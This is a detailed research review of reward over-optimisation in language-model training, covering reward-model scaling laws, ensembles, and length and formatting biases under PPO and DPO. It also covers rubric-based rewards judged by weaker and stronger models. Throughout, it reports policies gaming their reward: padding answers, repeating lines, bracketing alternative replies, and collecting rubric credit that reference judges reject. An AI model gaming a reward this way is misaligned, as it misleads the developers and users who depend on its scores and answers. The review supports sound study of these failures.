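Real reward models probably don't have heavy tails. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama model with the reward model Starling 7B, the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. But they tested only two fairly small reward models, and a stronger search might have found texts with higher scores. They also note that training might not find a policy that exploits heavy tails even if one exists, and that a bounded reward would prevent the problem.

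The penalty's strength still matters when tails are light. For a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the judge overrates an answer by one point, that error multiplies the answer's odds by 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact loss from training on an imperfect reward and shows that this exponential factor drives it. Weakening the penalty can therefore make moderate errors dominate, even if they were harmless before.

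Penalties other than KL may work better when proxy scores have heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) simulated such proxies. Under a KL penalty, the true score rose with the proxy score and then fell. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL, penalized rare, extreme departures from the starting model more heavily, and the true score tracked the proxy score more steadily.

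### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later simulations copy. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge. For each pair of answers, it chose the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the policy's answers with the large one.

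The reference judge's score rose and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the reference score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning with PPO: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes the effect that reverses them. In best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In PPO, the score returns to its starting value at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The PPO formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well.

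They also varied the main ingredients:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the fall came later and was gentler. In PPO, α hardly changed.
- More comparisons gave better answers and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help, while four times as many new ones helped a lot.
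- A larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have pushed. At the same proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak.
- The KL penalty, which worked no better than stopping early, raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the reference score.

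Gao and colleagues point out that the fall doesn't fit independent normal errors. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

The formula predicts a higher final score if developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model during a PPO run. Splitting the run into k equal rounds would add β × d × log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and the researchers didn't test it.

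Later work finds the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the reference score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained against an LLM judge with rubrics. A stronger judge's score peaked near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising.

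Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Under this rule, the best achievable gain from M comparisons is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the limit set by the data by only about 40%, and would roughly double the KL divergence worth using.

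To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reference judge with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They recorded the highest reference score that each proxy reached with n up to 8,192. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. M and its square root fitted far worse, but log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. Under either logarithmic fit, extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns.

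### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, using several should cancel some of them. In the equal-variance example above, averaging five judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, and the best of 16 plans improves by 1.61 points, compared with 1.25 for one judge. But if half of each judge's error variance is common to all of them, the improvement is 1.40 points, and adding more judges could never raise it above 1.44. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of reward models grows, the policy approaches the one that their average score would produce, including any bias they share.

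Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested such ensembles with a 7-billion-parameter reference judge. In some runs they flipped 25% of the judge's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

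In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, the reference score never fell under the two cautious methods. It did fall under the plain average when the labels were noisy, since one model that badly overrates an answer can still pull the average up. With noisy labels, ensembles ended with a reference score about 75% higher than single reward models did. In PPO, the cautious methods alone reduced the drop in reference score, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly lowered the final score.

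The reward models in an ensemble can share everything except their output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers, which worked about as well as an ensemble of three separate models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

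Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best because their members had less in common. When these ensembles were used to choose the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. In PPO, single reward models often showed the rise and fall. Ensembles from different pretraining runs showed it only when their members were the smallest models.

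Even in these ensembles, the reward models shared weaknesses. After the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data, although the annotators had not favoured lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. In each case, all five reward models gave higher scores to the new style. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls but can all make the same mistake on answers very different from the training data, in which case penalising disagreement doesn't help.

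### What simulated judges leave out

In all these simulations, whatever the reference judge prefers counts as quality. Suppose the large reward model slightly favours long answers and the small one learns this from its labels. Both scores then rise as the policy's answers get longer, which counts as an improvement even though people might not find the answers better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. This gap is serious for length and formatting, because the labels themselves may contain the bias.

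A reference judge can also be too similar to the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking when PaLM 2 was the judge. A simulation whose reference judge and proxies come from the same model family could therefore make training look safer than it is.

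Coste and colleagues added random mistakes to the labels, which simulates annotators who disagree but not annotators who share a preference, such as a liking for bullet points.

Gao and colleagues also expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. Their policies had at most 6 billion parameters and belonged to the GPT-3 generation. The newer experiments by Aouad and colleagues use much stronger models, but the experiments only select or reweight answers written by an unchanged model. A policy in training can also learn to write answers that its starting model would almost never have produced.

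## Training runs that isolate length and formatting

To find out whether ordinary preference data makes a policy write longer answers, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used three existing datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two long answers to a general question.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange sites. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
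- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies from a language model. Its developers prompted the model for a helpful reply and an unhelpful one, and counted the helpful one as preferred.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it. The answers got longer every time. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bin. If the average is no higher after training in any bin, the whole gain comes from longer answers.

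| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from length. The 2% figure for the remainder is uncertain because few answers before training were as long as those after it, which left little to compare within each length bin. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths stayed closer together and the remainder rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the 256-token limit, so PPO had less room to raise the reward by making them longer.

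A gain from length sometimes reflects a better answer. One WebGPT question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and went through the other options. But when the model was asked why adults don't roll out of bed, training turned one reasonable sentence into a long paragraph, which added that some people may simply choose to stay in the same position while asleep.

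### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As another comparison, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. A panel of prompted OpenAI models compared the results with the starting model's ordinary answers. The table gives the win rates, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

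| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length as the reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Same, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons. This reflects poorly on the reward models, but it doesn't show that the judges simply counted words. On WebGPT, the length-only policy beat the starting model while adding an average of 18 tokens, whereas choosing the longest of eight samples added 41 and didn't beat it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model. Repetitive padding is very unlikely under that model, so the policy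 may add description instead. They acknowledge that the judges may also have favoured length.

### How a slight preference becomes a large one

The bias toward longer answers starts in the preference data. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, and in some of those it was presumably the better answer.

The reward model then exaggerates the preference for longer answers. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, reward had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model separated each training pair over several passes through the data. Its confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so it was learning little from them. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs it separated confidently, and when it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer. Length is easy to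 detect, and most of the other reasons people preferred an answer were apparently too hard for this model to learn. The WebGPT reward model was right on 61.5% of test pairs, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

The policy amplifies the bias again because it maximises the reward rather than just matching the preferences in the data. Suppose a reward model has learned only that long answers beat short ones 55.7% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it scores a long answer 0.23 points higher. With the KL penalty of 0.04 used in these experiments, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a long answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it.

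Scores from a reward model for harmlessness correlated at about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO against this reward model didn't make the answers longer, so the growth in other runs comes from their reward models and not from PPO itself.

### Fixes that mostly failed

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, leaving out answers over a length limit, and rescaling the rewards in each batch. The length penalty raised the reward only on RLCD, and leaving out long answers raised it only on WebGPT. Where the reward rose, the answers were usually shorter than with standard PPO but still longer than the starting model's. The judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers only 41% to 49% of the time.

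Changing the reward model's training data gave more varied results. One method was to remove pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On Stack, this produced the best outcome of the study. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203, and beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right on 52.6% of test pairs, barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing the data only reduced the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

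Another method added training pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. This roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT, to 0.35, and didn't reduce accuracy on any dataset. Policies still wrote longer answers than the starting model, and the judges preferred their answers to standard PPO's only on Stack. No method worked on all three datasets.

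### DPO lengthens answers too

DPO can make a model's answers much longer even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and trains on a fixed set of answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens to 75.7 for the dialogues, and 37.9 to 35.2 for the summaries). After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than was typical of the data. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, made them longer still.

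The explanation involves the score that DPO assigns to each answer in place of a reward. This score had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. A developer who checked for length bias on held-out preference pairs would therefore have found almost none.

To counter the growth, Park and colleagues subtract α times the answer's length from the reward in the RLHF objective. The ideal policy then multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp((reward − α × length)/β). Solving this for the reward gives the DPO score plus α × length, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out in comparisons. The new loss is:

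loss = −log logistic(score of chosen − score of rejected + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

The plus sign before α makes the policy learn less from a win by a longer answer, though it may look like a reward for length, because the length term already accounts for part of the win. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen dinner plan is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. At the start of training both scores are zero, so the formula already gives the chosen plan a 73% chance of winning, and the size of the update is proportional to the remaining 27%. If the chosen plan is 100 tokens shorter, the percentages are reversed and the update is 2.7 times as large.

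With this loss, answers were only slightly longer than before DPO. GPT-4 compared them with the preferred answers in the data, and the win rates were about the same as with standard DPO, although GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Raising β also shortens DPO's answers, but at the same average length, the length-regularised policies had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries than policies trained with a high β.

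Standard DPO nearly doubled the length of the dialogue answers within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while the regularised run kept improving and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly learns to write longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good ones. They tested only one small model and two datasets.

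The DPO loss itself may be part of the problem. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer gives training more terms to change. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO is sensitive to length. It also reports that changing how the loss computes likelihood improved results and made answers 10% to 40% shorter. But DPO doesn't always lengthen answers more than PPO does. In a small test by Singhal and colleagues, DPO took WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 164, compared with 230 for PPO.

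### Bold type and lists

In a similar experiment, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately added a formatting bias to a preference dataset. They first removed every answer with bold type or lists, then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was preferred. They tested each reward model on 200 more such pairs for each formatting feature. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer half the time.

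| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

That 0.70% is a few hundred pairs among tens of thousands. They have so much influence because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so that is all the reward model can learn from them. Answers in ordinary preference data differ in other ways too, but people could easily produce a few hundred pairs where the answers were close and formatting decided the choice. The reward model trained without any biased pairs still slightly preferred bold, so removing formatted answers from the data didn't fully remove the bias.

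The researchers then trained policies against a reward model with both biases, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold. Iterative DPO draws new answers from the policy in each of three rounds, while offline DPO collects all its answers at the start. The last two rows are earlier models by other developers, who used the same starting model and reward models without the added pairs:

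| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 |
| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3 |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4 |

Training on the policy's latest answers increased formatting more than offline DPO did with the same number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues explain that the reward model keeps scoring these new answers, so a pattern it rewards in one round is reinforced in the next. Best-of-n sampling, which selects answers without training the model, had a milder effect. With a different Llama 3 model, the share of answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew.

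The last two rows make the cause less clear. Nobody had planted a bias in those reward models, yet the RLHFlow model used more bold than any of the deliberately biased policies. Zhang and colleagues don't report an online run with their unbiased reward model, so we can't tell how much of the formatting came from the added pairs. The experiment does show that a tiny amount of data can bias a reward model, and that ordinary training can add at least as much formatting.

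Iterative DPO also tripled the AlpacaEval 2 score. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, while results on harder maths and coding hardly changed. Some of the AlpacaEval 2 gain may come from bold type and lists, which the benchmark's length correction doesn't adjust for.

### Correcting the reward

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount per character or token from the reward, as RLHFlow did. But reward models use different scales, so a penalty that is negligible for one can make another give short answers higher scores.

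Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use the scores themselves to estimate how much to correct for length. They assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. For each answer, they predict the reward from length with a local regression, which gives the most weight to answers of similar length. They then subtract the prediction, so the corrected score shows how much better the answer scored than others about as long. The method requires no retraining and corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

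Across 33 reward models, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty. The researchers also used the corrected scores to choose pairs for DPO, with two policies and two reward models. These are the averages over the four combinations:

| Scores used to choose the pairs | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Average characters | Eight tests with known answers |
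|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 35.4 | 1,744 | 63.2 |
| Original reward | 52.2 | 2,328 | 58.9 |
| Fixed penalty | 58.0 | 1,726 | 60.4 |
| Local regression | 60.5 | 1,826 | 60.7 |

Each correction stopped most or all of the growth in length and raised the win rate. The fixed penalty accounts for most of the improvement, so the regression's main advantage is needing less tuning. DPO still lowered the average score on tests with known answers, but by less than it did with the original reward.

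The method relies on the assumption that longer answers are no better on average, so it can also remove credit for useful content, as the benchmarks' length corrections can. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that removes only part of the estimated bonus, but the developer has to decide how much.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds the correction into the reward model, which has two output layers, one for quality and one for length. The model learns to predict people's choices from the sum of the two scores. Extra terms in the loss push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one, and keep the weights of the two layers from overlapping. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score as the reward.

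ODIN lowered the reward's Kendall rank correlation with length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When GPT-4 compared policies of the same average length, those trained with ODIN generally did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter's training included a length penalty and other adjustments. Eight students who rated some of the answers also preferred ODIN's.

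The near-zero correlation overstates how much of the bias is gone. When people had preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Together with its accuracy on the other pairs, this means ODIN picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. A likely reason is that the loss measures correlation over a batch of answers to different prompts, and this correlation can be zero even if the model usually favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

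Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-layer design to formatting by counting bold words and list items instead of tokens. The reward model's preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Deleting every pair that contained formatting removed the bias just as well, but it also removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. They checked the corrected model on test pairs and on existing models' answers, so the results don't show how a policy would behave after training against it.

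All of these methods aim to ignore length, which is wrong when a user asks for 100 words. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) teaches the reward model when length matters. Ordinary training compares two answers to one prompt. Cai and colleagues add comparisons of one answer under two prompts, the original and a copy with a length requirement. They train the model to score a good answer higher under the original prompt than under a requirement it breaks, and a poor answer higher under a requirement it meets than under the original. Because the answer is the same in both cases, the model can't rely on length alone and has to check it against the request. They report more accurate reward models than with ODIN, and a DPO version with higher win rates and shorter answers than the methods they compared it with.

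### Length exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Policies still exploit length when developers train them against a judge that rewards it. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained policies to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model judged how well each prediction matched the real line in meaning and information, and the policies started from the same model. The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy could reason before answering. Two people then compared the predictions with the real lines. They preferred the untrained model's prediction to the real line 36.5% of the time, but never preferred a prediction from a policy trained against the judge.

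Many of the winning predictions were implausibly long speeches. Others repeated earlier lines word for word, included needless questions, or put several alternative replies in brackets so that one might match. Gandhi and colleagues stopped some of the simpler tricks by filtering the answers and added a reward based on length, but say that this led to other exploits. They mention this in one sentence, without figures or a description of the new exploits, so it is weak evidence on its own. It fits Lamparth and colleagues' finding that a length penalty made answers shorter but overconfident. Zhang and colleagues report a similar case in OffsetBias, a reward model made by retraining an existing one to reduce several biases, including length bias. Its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

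The problem also affects models that reason at length before answering. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe reward models that score individual reasoning steps and rate longer steps higher even when the logic is the same. They also describe policies that fill their reasoning with repeated thoughts and pointless self-corrections. Answers can also get longer when models are trained with rubric-based rewards.

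Most of the controlled experiments used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the largest commercial models still gain from length. Developers now know about the bias, and some recent reward models overcorrect for it. Stronger judges may also help. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but used the small Qwen judge for training because Opus cost too much and had usage limits.

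## Training runs checked by a second judge

A judge that is too expensive to train against can still grade occasional samples of the policy's answers. Yang and colleagues trained policies against GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, they tested the policies on new prompts and had the answers graded by both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token.

Sonnet is the reference judge in this design. If both scores rise, the answers are probably improving. If the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's score falls, the policy has probably learned something that only the training judge rewards. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison, but their training judges had learned from the reference judge's labels.

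The test depends on the direction of the curves, not the distance between them. If the reference judge always scores answers ten points too low, its whole curve is ten points lower, but every rise and fall stays the same size. If a judge wrongly accepts a fifth of all unmet criteria, its score is 20% plus 0.8 times the true score, so it still rises and falls with quality. A fixed bias in either judge therefore can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

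The reference judge can mislead if its errors change along with the answers. If it penalizes lists, for example, its score will fall as the policy learns to write more of them, even if readers don't mind. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule this out, so they also read the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports the reference judge's verdict.

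As in the simulations, errors the judges share are harder to find because both judges' scores can keep rising. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical answers, gives some evidence of such errors. Measured quality fell less with a judge from the training judge's model family than with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After training, the same-family judge accepted the answer and DeepSeek rejected it on nearly half of the physician-written criteria, up from about a quarter before.

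### Rubric rewards

These studies train on rubric rewards. Each prompt comes with its own list of weighted criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A rubric reward adds up these separate verdicts, whereas WildBench's checklists only guide a single overall grade. The separate verdicts let a developer see which criteria raised or lowered an answer's reward, which an ordinary reward model doesn't show.

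A rubric for the week of cheap vegetarian dinners might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all seven nights | 5 | Met | Met |
| Contains no meat or fish | 5 | Met | Met |
| Costs less than £40 | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Includes a shopping list | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Has clear headings | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Plan A gets the higher reward even though it costs too much and the user asked for cheap dinners. Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several easier ones.

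Writing such lists by hand is slow, so developers often have language models do it. Several of these studies use RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. Its medical rubrics average about 30 criteria per prompt, and a judge usually grades all of them in one call.

### Weak and strong training judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

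They also compared all five models with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On macro-F1, a measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o mini scored about 75. The panel therefore matched the experts more closely than the weak judge did, but no more closely than the strong judge. The answers being graded came from GPT-4 models, so this comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades a policy trained against a judge.

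With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's score rose less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, so the policy improved before it stalled.

To measure how much of the new reward came from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They define the exploitation rate as:

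exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credit that GPT-4o mini gave. The true share may be higher, since a single dissenting panel member keeps a criterion out of the count. But the rate is a share, so it also rises when real improvements run out and mistakes stay as common as before. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a bigger policy didn't solve the problem.

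On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics from physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge lost some quality after step 200. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, its score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by that step, then fell to 0.28. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.32 and stayed there.

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. They fall into three groups of similar size:

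- In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. An example would be full credit for "lists seven dinners with their prices" when the plan has no prices.
- In 35% the judge gave credit for something that the answer implied but didn't state. A plan full of lentils and rice might pass a criterion that requires it to state the weekly cost.
- In 29% the judge matched too loosely, and accepted the right general topic or a related idea in place of the specific claim.

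The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both. Other language models described and sorted the cases, so the categories also depend on model judgments.

### When the rubric leaves things out

A stronger judge can apply a rubric more accurately, but it can't add what the rubric leaves out. To see how much this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the pairs twice, once with the rubrics and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

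When the judges worked without a rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges rated the trained model lower overall, so the result isn't specific to one judge, but it depends partly on the instructions they were given. They were told to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, with a 7 for none and a 1 for five or more. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters versus 2,086), so they would tend to lose points even if the same share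 of their claims were wrong. That may be a sensible way to grade medical advice, but no human readers took part, and some might have given more credit for completeness.

The size of the reversal also depends on the prompts. On HealthBench's questions, the same policy wrote answers of about 3,400 characters, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points below the starting model's. When both methods gave a clear winner, the judges without a rubric chose the starting model 57% of the time. In science, the policy trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons against its starting model without a rubric, a smaller loss than in medicine.

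Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics cover. They had a language model classify 12,956 medical criteria. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, had 90.2% of the weight. Fault criteria, which penalise problems such as false statements, had only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead or bore the reader. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

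This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is correlational. When the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, its answers also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more wrong ones, though the share of claims that were wrong did not go up. An experiment that gave faults more weight would be a stronger test.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds a similar reversal but blames the weighted sum. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics and measured two things. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of general criteria from physicians, for example whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in other advice. The researchers then kept the training criteria the same and changed how the verdicts turn into a reward:

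| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Credit only for groups of criteria met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

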